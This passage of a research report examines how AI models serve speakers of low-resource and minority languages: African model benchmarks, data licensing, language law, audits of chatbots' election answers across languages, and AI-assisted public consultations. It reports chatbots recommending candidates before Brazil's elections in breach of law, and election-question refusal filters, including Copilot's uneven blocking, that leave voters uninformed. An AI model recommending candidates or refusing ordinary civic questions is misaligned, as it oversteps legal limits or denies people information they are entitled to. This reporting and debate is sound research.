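| Aya-101 | 13 | 94.6 | 0.0 | 65.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3 or 3.1 | 70 | 68.4 | 8.2 | 41.3 | 18.8 |

MzansiLM beat a Llama model 560 times its size at finding names in text and sorting news. The comparison favors MzansiLM, because its developers trained a version on examples of each task, while Llama had only instructions and perhaps a few examples. But communities face the same choice in practice between training a small model for a narrow job and using a large one without training it for that job.

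AfroXLMR, which labels text but does not write it, did even better. Researchers, including Masakhane members, adapted it from an older model to work with African languages. After training on the labelled examples, it scored about 90 at finding names. A few thousand sentences labelled by speakers helped more on this task than 69 billion extra parameters. A town council could use a model like this on one cheap computer to send letters written in isiXhosa to the right department.

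The small models cannot do much else. Guessing gives about 25 on the reading test, so MzansiLM and InkubaLM barely understood the passages, and they solved almost none of the maths problems. Llama scored 86.8 on the same maths problems in English, so most of its difficulty came from the language. MzansiLM did well at one writing task, turning structured facts into isiXhosa sentences. It scored 20.7 on a measure of overlap with human versions, against 16.8 for a larger Google model and 8.9 for Aya. It was far behind both at writing headlines.

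InkubaLM's developers claimed that it performed comparably with much larger models, but their own figures only partly support this. It was the best of seven models at judging sentiment in Swahili. It averaged 26.2 on a knowledge test in five African languages, where guessing gives about 25, and 33.5 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing gives about 33. Some of the larger models also scored only a little above chance, so comparable performance often meant that none of the models had learned the skill. Lombard and colleagues wrote that InkubaLM matched or exceeded Llama 3 8B on these tests, but Llama was ahead on both in Tonja and colleagues' results. *Lugha-Llama* (2025) gives InkubaLM an average of 32.9 on the second test across 16 African languages, also no better than chance.

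Most of these papers leave out the leading commercial models, but the Sunflower paper includes some. Akera and colleagues tested Sunflower's translation in 31 Ugandan languages against systems including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the larger version of Sunflower came first in 24 languages. They also asked, in Acholi, how to apply for a passport. Sunflower listed the steps. ChatGPT misread the question as asking the distance to a place called Atwero, which is actually part of the Acholi for "how can I". The developers chose this example, but a citizen who asked ChatGPT that question would not have learned how to apply.

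AI4Bharat reported a similar result in 2023, when its translation model for the 22 Indian languages matched or beat Google's and Microsoft's services in most of them. Both results were in translation, against systems that the companies have since replaced. The round-trip tests showed that Google's cheaper models now translate far better than the open models that communities adapt. A regional model is therefore most likely to keep its lead in languages that companies do not work on, and may lose it in any language they take up.

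### Coverage and control

In September 2026 about 60 organisations signed the Gates Foundation's joint commitment, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*. The signatories include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI's foundation, as well as Masakhane, Lelapa AI, Sunbird AI, AI4Bharat and Bhashini. Te Hiku Media is not among them. The signatories aim for an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of under-represented languages to be able to use AI in their own language and voice within five years. They promise openly licensed data, benchmarks that track progress, working tools, and protection for privacy, consent and data sovereignty, meaning a community's right to govern data about itself.

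The commitment has no budget, and it does not define how well a tool must work before a person counts as able to use it. The target also leaves room to skip most languages. It happens to equal the total number of speakers that Joshi and colleagues counted in resource classes 0 to 3. Of those people, 2.4 billion spoke just 269 languages, and the remaining billion spoke the 2,191 languages in class 0. A partner that wants to reach the most people for its money will start with languages like Bhojpuri and Indonesian, and could meet 70 per cent of the target without supporting any class 0 language.

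Five months earlier, Olofsson had argued that adding languages to a model is not the same as including their speakers. Olofsson says companies and donors commit a "dataset fallacy" when they assume that a language is included once it is in the training data. This leaves communities, in Olofsson's view, with little say over how others collect, label or use their language, or over how to judge whether a model works. Olofsson wants communities to have the authority to make these decisions, not just to be consulted, and cites Masakhane and Te Hiku's project as examples.

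There is evidence that local people catch faults that outsiders miss. Besides the Te Hiku case, Olofsson cites UbuntuGuard, a safety test with difficult questions written by 155 experts in six African countries. It showed that tests designed around English overestimate how safe models are in African languages. This evidence supports giving speakers a role in testing, which the joint commitment also allows, but it does not show that they need to own the model.

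The argument for expanding coverage is that most communities have no organisation like Te Hiku. An Acholi speaker who needs a passport gains from a correct answer whoever owns the chatbot, and it could take decades for every language to have its own institution. The argument for community control is strongest where the interests of owners and speakers conflict. A company can stop supporting a language, change a model's political answers or sell access to police, and users who have no authority over it can only complain. Government control would not remove the conflict either, because speakers may want to use their language to criticise the state that runs their translation platform.

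### Open data and restricted licences

The joint commitment calls for data under open licences that every builder can use and for respect for data sovereignty, two aims that are hard to reconcile. An open licence normally lets anyone use the data for any purpose and cannot be withdrawn from people who already have a copy, so a community that adopts one gives up the power to refuse particular users or uses.

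Open data lets new projects build on earlier ones. A small university team could build MzansiLM because eight text collections were free to use, and Sunflower draws on datasets from Masakhane, Google and Meta. Commercial developers can also use open data to add a language to products that speakers already have on their phones. But the firms with the most computing power gain the most, and the people who recorded or translated the material usually get nothing further. Sacred or private knowledge also cannot be recalled once it is released.

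Restricted licences have the opposite effects. Te Hiku can ask for something in return and turn away a buyer who wants to monitor Māori speakers. But a student with a good idea must ask permission, and somebody has to judge each request and check that users keep their promises. Large companies may find it simpler to scrape the web, which would leave speakers with worse versions of mainstream tools. There is also Fraser's question about who speaks for a counterpublic. Eighty-four per cent of the members of Te Hiku's tribes live outside the Far North, and they depend on an organisation based there to decide what happens to their relatives' voices.

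Some groups are trying to share language data on restricted terms. Under conditions listed in an RNZ media release about work with Te Hiku, nobody may rebroadcast or reuse recordings except as agreed, and Te Hiku's tools must be reviewed for how well they handle dialect. In 2025, Lelapa AI announced its own data framework and licence, meant to share the benefits of a dataset with the community it came from. Such terms depend on buyers who would rather pay for data than scrape it. They will work best for material that is not on the web, such as radio archives, which is also the material models most lack.

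### What the law requires

Olofsson claims that no regulation in any major jurisdiction would stop someone from deploying a high-risk AI system that works reliably in one language and badly in another. The laws and treaties Olofsson names, from the European Union, South Korea and the Council of Europe, do not require equal performance across languages.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to one than Olofsson acknowledges. It classes some systems as high-risk, including those that help decide who gets public benefits and those meant to influence how people vote. Developers must train and test these systems on data that are sufficiently representative of the people concerned, and take account of where customers will use them. They must also declare how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. A regulator could use these duties against a benefits system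 tested only in Spanish but used for claims written in Catalan. But the Act doesn't mention language as a measure of performance, so the outcome would depend on how the duties are interpreted.

Nobody can test that interpretation soon. Olofsson expected the Act to be fully in force in August 2026, but an amendment has since postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and elections, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

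The United States has narrower rules that apply to whoever uses the tool. In 2024 the federal health department told hospitals and insurers that receive its money to have a qualified human translator check machine translations of critical documents. The Voting Rights Act requires areas with enough citizens who speak certain languages and know little English to provide voting materials in those languages, and federal rules require those materials to be accurate. An official who published a bad machine translation of a ballot guide could break these rules. The health and voting rules contradict the broadest form of Olofsson's claim, but they cover few activities and languages. In March 2025 President Trump also revoked an order from 2000 that had told all federal agencies to serve people with limited English.

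In New Zealand, Māori can appeal to the Treaty of Waitangi, which British representatives and Māori chiefs signed in 1840. Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Mana Raraunga Data Sovereignty* treats it as a guarantee of Māori rights to data about Māori, but those rights do not include a right to a chatbot that speaks Māori well. The treaty has also helped Māori speech technology indirectly. In 1986 the tribunal that hears claims under it reported on the state's treatment of the Māori language. That report and a later court case over the sale of state broadcasting assets helped bring about a network of tribal radio stations. One of them, Te Hiku, trained its speech recognisers partly on the tapes it had kept.

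## What chatbots tell voters in different languages, 2023 to 2026

Few laws require a chatbot to work equally well in every language, so what voters learn from one depends mostly on how its developer trained and tested it in their language. About a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily, according to *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) by de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit that studies extremism and disinformation. Only a small share of US voters knowingly ask chatbots about politics and elections, but 60 per cent of Americans report reading the AI summaries that search engines show with their results.

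### Ten American states in English and Spanish

ISD published the study on 3 September 2026, two months before the US midterm elections. It covers ten states, which the researchers chose partly because their voting rules had recently changed or faced legal challenges. For each state they wrote 15 ordinary questions, such as "Can someone else return my ballot for me in Arizona?", and five leading questions about disputed claims, such as "Are mail-in ballots used for voter fraud in Michigan?" They put all 200 questions to the free versions of six models in both languages, which produced 2,400 answers. They let the models search the web and set each one's location to the state in question.

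Before grading the ordinary questions, the researchers used official sources to write a full answer to each, including deadlines, exceptions and pending changes to the law. A language model compared every response with the reference answer and flagged possible faults, and then seven analysts gave each response one of four grades. The top grade was for responses that were accurate, specific and clear. The next was for responses that were right on the main point but left out something a voter might need, such as a required step or a deadline. The other two were for outdated responses and inaccurate ones.

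In English, 71 per cent of answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55 per cent in Spanish. Every model did worse in Spanish:

| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Accurate and complete in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | about 63% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% |
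| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

Outdated or inaccurate answers rose from 12 per cent in English to 18 per cent in Spanish, but omissions accounted for nearly two thirds of the overall gap between the languages. When asked in Spanish whether people can vote by mail in a given state, the models answered fully only 42 per cent of the time, 35 percentage points less than in English. They left out deadlines, listed only some of the accepted identity documents, or did not mention that a voter without the right document can often cast a provisional ballot, which officials check later. Literal translation also blurred distinctions, such as the one between a polling place and a county election office. The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

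Part of the problem may be that the models did not always look anything up. When they answered ordinary questions without citing a source, only a third of the answers were complete, and in Spanish less than a tenth were. When the models did cite sources, the mix was similar in both languages, mostly government sites. De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that the models had the information but left it out, so the gap is unlikely to close by itself as models improve. The table partly supports this conclusion. GPT-5.5 was best in English and had the smallest gap, but Gemini was second in English and scored about 20 points lower in Spanish.

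English speakers also got wrong answers. Muse Spark twice gave the date of Election Day as 4 November instead of 3 November. Every model warned in at least one of the two languages that a missing or wrong date on the envelope could void a Pennsylvania postal ballot, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. Models gave outdated rules like this one in both languages.

The language gap almost disappeared on the leading questions. The models rejected the false or misleading claim in 91 per cent of English answers and 89 per cent of Spanish ones, and endorsed it in four of 300 English answers and seven of 300 Spanish ones. Journalists and fact-checkers have covered the best-known claims of election fraud heavily, so models have plenty of material to draw on. The models did worse on vaguer worries about voting machines or about people collecting other voters' ballots. Spanish answers were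 also harder to check. One in six had no links, compared with about 3 per cent in English, and fewer sent the user to an official source.

Outside elections, chatbots' handling of false claims has varied by language. The Social Science Research Council cites an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, that tested how chatbots handle false news stories in seven languages. The chatbots failed 55 per cent of the time in Russian, 48 in Spanish, 43 in English and 34 in French. NewsGuard attributes the Russian and Chinese results to low-quality sources and state propaganda in those languages, so the quality of the text in a language evidently matters as well as the amount.

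The main weakness of the ISD study is that each model answered each question only once per language, and a model may answer differently the next time. This hardly affects the overall gap, which rests on 900 ordinary answers in each language. A single model gave only 150 per language, so GPT-5.5's drop of 7 points could be chance, while a drop of more than 20 almost certainly is not. The researchers queried five of the models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards in the consumer apps. Meta offers no comparable interface, so they typed its questions in by hand, and its results are not strictly comparable. They asked no follow-up questions, although a real voter might well ask about deadlines next. The ten states are also harder cases than average because their rules keep changing.

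Companies have changed their products since the researchers collected the chatbots' answers in June. On 20 October, two weeks before the vote, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT now showed US users registration deadlines and polling places "across languages". The information comes from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles it with election officials. ISD's figures may therefore understate how well ChatGPT served Spanish speakers by November.

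### The 2024 test in Arizona

Before the 2024 presidential election, journalists and researchers tested five models in English and Spanish with 25 questions that an Arizona voter might ask. Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* reports that 52 per cent of the Spanish answers were inaccurate, compared with 43 per cent of the English ones. At least two fact-checkers rated each of the 250 answers, marking it inaccurate if it included anything demonstrably false or a broken link.

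Comparing these figures with ISD's does not establish that inaccurate answers in Spanish fell from 52 to 18 per cent, or that the gap grew from 9 points to 16, because the studies used different methods. Proof News counted a single false detail or dead link as a failure, while ISD's main figure measures completeness as well as accuracy. Proof News also mixed practical questions with disputed ones about fraud, which ISD scored separately, and it covered one state and an older generation of models. Grading rules can greatly change results. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that when the company Forum AI tested four chatbots in 2026, nearly 36 per cent of their answers on elections contained a factual error, but 90 per cent failed once it also counted bias and poor choice of sources. The 2024 gap is also only about 11 answers out of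 125 and could be due to chance.

When Proof News asked in Spanish what a "federal only voter" is, Meta's Llama 3 described voting in Mexico, and Claude told the user to contact the authorities in their own country, giving Mexico and Venezuela as examples. The term refers to Arizonans who have not proved their citizenship and may vote only in federal elections. ISD's questions were unlikely to reveal this kind of error because they named the state. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) reports that when seven American and Chinese models were given short questions that did not specify a country, the language of the question influenced which country's institutions a model assumed. The test covered only English and Chinese, but the risk of getting an answer about the wrong country seems greatest for migrants and for minorities whose language is the main one of another country.

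Switching to English would not fully protect these voters either, because leading models performed worse for users with lower English proficiency (MIT News, *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users*, 2026).

### Sri Lanka, Ghana and Senegal

Spanish has far more training text than most languages, so the American results are a poor guide to how chatbots answer in Tamil or Wolof. Few published tests cover election answers in low-resource languages, and most are small.

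The best timed of these studies is *Biased by Design?*, from the Berlin nonprofit Democracy Reporting International. It reports how ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and DeepSeek answered 16 questions about voting, asked in Sinhala, Tamil and English a month before Sri Lanka's local elections of May 2025. The chatbots were right 71.9 per cent of the time in Sinhala, 68.8 in English and 64.1 in Tamil. The organisation calls this a clear linguistic inequality, but the scores amount to 46, 44 and 41 correct answers out of 64, and chance could easily produce such a difference.

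One error did depend on the language. When asked in Tamil how to register, all four chatbots wrongly said that voters could do so at regional offices. All four also gave wrong or outdated lists of the main candidates, often from earlier elections. The Election Commission's website had no current list at the time, so a chatbot that searched it would not have found one. ISD expects gaps like the Spanish one in other languages, but the chatbots in the Sri Lankan test did no worse in Sinhala than in English. Nearly all Sinhala text comes from Sri Lanka, which may help with questions about the country, whereas much of the Tamil text online comes from India.

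The results from Ghana were much worse. Democracy Reporting International's *Bots on Ballots* describes a test of four chatbots in November 2024, three weeks before the national elections, with 11 questions in English and four Ghanaian languages. ChatGPT answered 73 per cent correctly in English but 18 per cent in Akan, the most widely spoken of the four. None of the chatbots gave a correct answer in Ga, the language of the area around the capital. Claude did better in Akan and Dagbani (82 per cent) than in English (55 per cent), but each question was asked only once, so the difference is nine correct answers against six, and a second run might reverse the order. The lack of any correct answer in 44 attempts at Ga is less likely to be due to chance, even allowing for the times when a chatbot declined to answer.

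In Senegal, chatbots gave only slightly more incorrect answers in Wolof than in French. The activist network AfricTivistes worked with the Berlin group to put 14 questions about the November 2024 legislative elections to five chatbots. AfricTivistes' *AI and Elections* (2025) dates the test to April 2025, five months after the vote. Its *AI Continues to Disinform Users on Electoral Questions* reports that 47 per cent of the Wolof answers were partly or completely incorrect, compared with 41 per cent in French, a difference of about four answers out of 70.

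The results of these three tests can't be meaningfully averaged, because the tests used different questions, grading scales and chatbots. Companies have since replaced the models tested, and translation into many low-resource languages has improved. It is unknown how well today's chatbots answer voters who write in Ga or Wolof.

### Who gets no answer

A company can also have its chatbot refuse election questions if it considers refusing safer than risking a wrong answer. In 2024 Microsoft did this for Copilot with a separate program on top of the language model. When the program detected an election question, it replaced the answer with a notice that Copilot could not respond and a suggestion to search on Bing.

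In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues tested Copilot in ten European languages. They wrote 100 questions, half about the 2024 European Parliament election and half about the US presidential election. After native speakers checked the translations, they submitted each question twice in each language, for a total of 2,000 queries. Copilot blocked 93 per cent of the questions about the European election in English but only 23 per cent in Greek. For the US election, the rate ranged from 96 per cent in English to 20 per cent in German.

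Lack of data cannot fully explain the differences, because German has more web text than Polish or Greek, yet Copilot blocked Polish questions far more often than German ones. Stanusch and colleagues could not determine whether missing data, a technical oversight or a decision by Microsoft was the cause. Three months later they repeated the European questions in four languages. The blocking rates were more equal, but only because they had all fallen to about 30 per cent. The English rate had been 90 per cent.

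Companies sometimes fix a chatbot's problems in one language after outsiders test it. The German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch says in *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* that its research before the 2024 state elections substantially improved Copilot's safeguards in German. Companies are less likely to make such fixes in languages without similar watchdogs.

Stanusch and colleagues think Greek speakers were worse off than English speakers because unblocked answers can be false, and they want consistent blocking. Democracy Reporting International also prefers refusals to a mixture of right and wrong answers, and praised Gemini for refusing 73 per cent of the questions in Ghana. But a refusal leaves the voter uninformed, and how much that matters depends on what else they can read. An English speaker who follows the link to Bing finds plenty of official guidance,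 while a Ga speaker who gets the same notice may find nothing in Ga. The Copilot audit counted blocked answers but not errors in the unblocked ones, so it does not show whether Greek or English speakers were better served.

Google's policy seems to have varied by place as well as by language. In the 2024 tests by Stanusch and colleagues, Gemini answered only 2 per cent of election questions, yet a year later it answered every question about voting in Sri Lanka, some of them incorrectly. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), Barmettler had models vote on Swiss referenda in the country's four national languages. Given only a short official summary, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 per cent of the time in German and 54 per cent in Romansh, which has about 60,000 regular speakers. Given the full official text in German, it refused only 13 per cent of the time. Grok refused more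 often when it had more text, and most often in French. These patterns look like unintended effects of how the filters work.

Subject matter affects refusals too. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examined requests for flyers and poems criticising those in power. Models refused 14 per cent of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34 per cent of requests about countries with restrictive ones. The study compared countries rather than languages, but many languages are spoken mainly in one restrictive country, and their speakers would face the higher refusal rate when asking for help criticising their own government.

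### Whether a model's politics change with the language

Chatbots sometimes tell people whom to support. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026) reports that Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok recommended candidates to users before Brazil's 2026 elections, in breach of electoral law. In the Sri Lankan test, the researchers asked which party to choose if they were worried about workers' rights or the rights of sexual minorities. They judged four of eight English answers biased, three of eight Tamil ones and one of eight Sinhala ones. Eight answers per language are too few to show that language caused the difference.

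For *Probing Politico-Economic Bias in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025), Nadeem, Dras and Naseem had native speakers translate the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online quiz, into Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Balochi and Pashto, all spoken in Pakistan. The quiz scores people from left to right on the economy and from libertarian to authoritarian on social questions. Most of the 13 models tested came out as left-wing and libertarian. OpenAI's GPT models moved towards the authoritarian side in four of the five languages, while Claude's position did not change.

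The shift may be real, but the method makes this uncertain. A separate program rated how strongly each response agreed with the statement, so some of the apparent movement could come from that program misreading Balochi or Pashto. Each model responded to each statement only once per language. The quiz was written for Western politics, as Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge, and fits poorly in a country where disputes center on Islamic law and tribal authority.

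Barmettler's Swiss study avoids several of these problems. It used 48 real federal referenda from 2021 to 2026, for which the government publishes an official booklet in all four languages, so each model read texts that carried the same content. The model had to reply with only yes or no, which left nothing for another program to interpret. Eight models answered often enough to compare:

| Model | Same answer in all four languages | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh |
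|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Command A | 77% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

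Only Llama and Mistral shifted by more than chance would explain. Mistral opposed most proposals in German but supported 82 per cent of those it answered in Romansh. It refused 42 per cent of the Romansh questions, so that figure comes from about 28 answers and would drop to roughly 48 per cent if refusals counted as no. Llama voted yes on nearly everything in Italian, which has a great deal of training text, so the instability was not limited to small languages.

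More yes votes do not mean a shift left or right, because some referenda proposed progressive changes and others conservative ones. In German, Mistral rejected both kinds at similar rates, which suggests a bias against change more than an ideology. The differences between languages also did not clearly match the divide between German-speaking and French-speaking Swiss voters, so the models were not reproducing the views of each language's speakers.

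Barmettler also found that 66 models agreed most with the Swiss left on a questionnaire of general policy questions, as models usually do on such tests. On the referenda, most of the flagship models agreed more with the parties of the centre. A model that gives more authoritarian answers to a quiz in Pashto, as in the Pakistani study, might therefore not favour authoritarian laws when asked about an actual bill.

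GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in Romansh as in German on nearly every vote, which is encouraging for small languages, though the test was easy in some respects. The model had a carefully written official text to work from and had to write only one word of Romansh. It may also have remembered the results, which would lead it to the same answer in every language. Its answers in German matched the actual outcome in 47 of 48 votes. Barmettler compared referenda held before and after the models' release and found no significant drop in how often the models' answers matched the outcome, but few votes came late enough to make this a strong test.

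## Translating and summarising citizens in public consultations, 2023 to 2026

Governments also ask citizens for their views between elections through public consultations, in which people send in comments or meet to discuss an issue before officials decide on it. Comments have no effect unless officials understand them, and speakers of small languages may depend on software for this. Language models can now transcribe, translate and summarise thousands of comments. Language also affects consultations in which people do all of this work themselves, so those provide a baseline for judging whether the models help.

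### Two citizens' assemblies in Luxembourg

Luxembourg has three official languages, Luxembourgish, French and German. About 47 per cent of its residents are foreigners, who cannot vote in national elections, and in a 2015 referendum the citizens refused by a large majority to give them the vote. The government later opened its first two national citizens' assemblies to foreigners. A citizens' assembly is a group of residents who meet repeatedly, hear experts and make recommendations. Both of these dealt with climate policy, and neither used AI. Verhasselt (2025), in *Deliberative Democracy Amidst the Tower of Babel*, compared how they handled language:

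| | Biergerkommitee (2021) | Klima-Biergerrot (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 30 | 100, including 40 substitutes |
| Working languages | Luxembourgish, French, German | Luxembourgish, French, English |
| Language requirement | Understand all three | Speak one |
| Interpreters | None | Yes, though not for everything |
| Foreigners (47% of residents) | 21% | 40% |
| University graduates (46% of residents) | 75% | 65% |

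The looser requirement probably helped the second assembly attract foreigners, but that assembly was also much larger, which makes it easier to match the population. Both assemblies included cross-border workers, who live in Belgium, France or Germany, so the share of foreign residents was probably lower than the table suggests. By one count, Portuguese is the second most spoken language in the country, but neither assembly sent out information in Portuguese. A member of the second assembly noticed that hardly any Portuguese speakers had come.

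Verhasselt judged the discussions from members' own accounts, so there is no count of how long speakers of each language talked. Members of the Biergerkommitee reported that they felt at ease with several languages and seldom held back because of them. Nine of the 13 who answered thought that one language had dominated, and some of them named a language they spoke less well, but none of the 13 wanted simultaneous interpretation. In a later article, *Exploring the (e)quality of a multilingual citizens' assembly* (2026), Verhasselt concludes that the mix of languages enriched the debate. However, these answers come from people who already understood all three languages, and the assembly included no one who needed an interpreter.

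The organisers of the climate assembly could not afford to translate everything, so in the first phase they divided members into one French-speaking, one English-speaking and two Luxembourgish-speaking groups. The official evaluation, *Evaluation report of the 2022 Luxembourg Climate Citizens' Assembly* (Paulis, Kies and Verhasselt, 2024), found that using several languages limited how the organisers could design the assembly but did not lower the quality of discussion. The government added measures inspired by the assembly to its national energy and climate plan. In January 2026 Luxembourg's Chamber of Deputies (2026) published a study that drew on both assemblies to examine whether to set up a permanent body of this kind.

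Verhasselt also analysed surveys of residents outside the assemblies. In early 2022, 61 per cent of 3,025 respondents rejected the statement that such assemblies cannot work properly in a multilingual setting, and about 16 per cent agreed with it. The number of languages people spoke made no difference to their answers, but those with only Luxembourgish nationality were more sceptical than foreigners. A few months later, some respondents read a short description of how the assembly handled language. On average this did not change their views, but people who were already sceptical became more so when they read about translation. Only about 90 sceptics can have read that description, so the result needs repeating. If it holds, better translation will not by itself persuade a majority to accept contributions from speakers of other languages.

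*Deliberative democracy amidst the Tower of Babel* (Verhasselt, 2026), a thesis summary, treats Luxembourg as the place where multilingual assemblies are most likely to succeed, because most residents speak at least three languages. Success there does not show that such assemblies would work where neighbours share no language and the state has little money for interpreters.

### From a voice message to a line in a report

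Suppose a city asks residents about public transport. A woman sends a voice message in Wolof saying that the last bus leaves before the market closes and that the clinic stop has no shelter. An AI consultation tool first transcribes the recording, with an error rate that can be many times higher than in English. A translation model then puts the text into the officials' language, and a language model splits it into separate points, one about the timetable and one about the shelter.

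Next, the software clusters the points. It converts each one into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that points with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then groups the points whose numbers are close together. Finally, a language model summarises each group, often with a count of the people who made the point, and officials read the summaries. Each step works on the output of the one before. If the translation wrongly says that the market closes before the last bus leaves, the woman's complaint is lost. The clustering software may then group her message with comments about shop opening hours, and the summary will not show the mistake.

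Some tools avoid part of this problem. On Pol.is, an online consultation platform, participants vote on one another's short statements, and the software groups people who voted alike without needing to interpret the statements. But participants who read a bad translation may still vote for something they oppose.

The main argument for these tools is scale. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) note in their position paper, *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, that a citizens' assembly typically has 50 to 200 members. An open call for comments can attract thousands of people, but it produces little real exchange, and officials struggle to extract anything useful from it. Town halls favour confident speakers with free time and tend to exclude non-native speakers. Software can read and translate each additional comment for very little money, and the cost of running a model for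 a given quality of work has fallen roughly tenfold a year. However, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland warn that minority viewpoints are often underrepresented in training text and in model-written summaries.

AI can also help people who know the official language but struggle to read official documents. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes iDem, an EU-funded project that simplifies official texts for migrants, elderly people and people with intellectual disabilities. In a sample of European Parliament and United Nations documents, 92 to 96 per cent of sentences needed simplifying. In one of the project's examples, "life expectancy at birth" becomes how long babies "were expected to live".

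The best-known trial of AI in deliberation was limited to the UK and did not test translation. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind asked 5,734 UK residents for their opinions on divisive issues and had a language model, the "Habermas Machine", draft statements that each group might accept. The model then revised the drafts in response to participants' criticisms. Sharoff reports that people preferred these statements to those of human mediators and that groups moved closer to agreement. But support grew more for majority positions than for minority ones, even though the revised statements mentioned the minority's criticisms. Speakers of a small language are nearly always a minority in a national consultation, so such a tool could work against them even if its translation were perfect. Using AI may also reduce participation. In a survey of 1,850 Germans that Sharoff cites, respondents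 were less willing to take part in deliberation when AI ran parts of it.

Multilingual uses are still rare. In 2026 a citizens' assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, a Luxembourg city of 38,000 people, placed a phone on each table to transcribe conversation in that table's language, while software translated the transcripts live. According to DemocracyNext's *Lessons from Esch-sur-Alzette's first tech-supported, multilingual citizens' assembly*, some members still interpreted the French for neighbours who did not speak it, whispering in Turkish or Arabic.

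Larger multilingual services mostly answer questions rather than collect opinions. India's agriculture ministry said in 2025 that its voice chatbot for farmers, Kisan e-Mitra, worked in 11 languages, was answering more than 20,000 questions a day and had answered over 9.5 million in total. Farmers can use it to ask about government payments, but not to argue for higher ones.

### What a faithful translation would keep

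Human interpreters change what people say too. *Fostering Multilingual Deliberation through Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Kalampokis, Karacapilidis and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that interpreters simplify and neutralise language, which can reduce conflict but also slow a discussion and make it less lively. The paper proposes software that would condense speech as an interpreter does and adjust to the mood in the room, including how polarised it is. One risk is that an angry complaint about police violence might reach officials as a mild request for better relations with the police, without the speaker knowing that the software had softened it.

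Some political words have no good equivalent. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (Zaghouani, 2026) gives the example of the Wolof word *demokaraasi*. Fieldwork in Senegal found that Wolof speakers associate it with solidarity and collective security more than with a choice between candidates. The dictionary translation is "democracy", so a summariser trained mostly on English could turn a call for more *demokaraasi* into a call for freer elections, when the speaker wanted neighbours and officials to look after one another. Zaghouani therefore wants every summary to link back to the passages it came from, though this helps only if someone on the organisers' side can read the original.

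### How small losses remove a proposal

Losses at several processing steps add up. In an invented example, 95 per cent of the majority-language contributions to a consultation reach the final record with their point intact, but only 60 per cent of the minority-language contributions do. A tool could produce the lower figure without being terrible at any one step. If each of four steps preserves 88 per cent of the points, together they preserve 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88, or about 60 per cent.

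Now suppose that 70 of the minority-language speakers, and no one else, ask for interpreters at the local hospital:

| | Minority-language contributions that survive | Contributions in the record | Those asking for interpreters | Share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No losses | 100 | 1,000 | 70 | 7.0% |
| Software alone | 60 | 915 | 42 | 4.6% |
| Software, with speakers checking | 80 | 935 | 56 | 6.0% |

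If the report lists only proposals that make up at least 5 per cent of the record, this one is left out when the consultation relies on software alone. Readers would conclude that few people wanted interpreters, although 70 per cent of the minority-language speakers had asked for them. If speakers of the language check the output and raise the survival rate to 80 per cent, the proposal stays in, because it needs a rate of only about 66 per cent to reach the threshold.

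Organisers could also correct the count for lost contributions. If speakers check a sample and find that 60 per cent of the contributions in their language survive, each surviving contribution can count as 1.67, and the proposal returns to 7 per cent once the majority's smaller losses are corrected in the same way. This works only if the lost contributions resemble the surviving ones, and they may not, since software that misreads the word for "interpreter" could lose all 70 at once. Reporting each language's results separately avoids the threshold problem, but a single column for Wolof speakers could hide their disagreements. Liz Thielen, the lead facilitator in Esch, says in DemocracyNext's *Join the Conversation* that diversity within language groups matters as much as diversity between them.

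### Parties that models handle less well

Losses can also depend on a speaker's politics. In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) tested how well ten models predict party programmes and parliamentary speeches in 37 languages. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text worse. A model that typically gives the next word or word piece a 1 in 20 chance has a perplexity of 20.

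In most of the languages, perplexity varied by party more than chance would explain. Lerner and Yvon ranked five party families in ten of the languages and gave each family a score from 0, for always coming last, to 4, for always coming first. Equal treatment would give every family 2. Across the ten models, social democrats scored between 3.0 and 3.3, and nationalist and radical right parties scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

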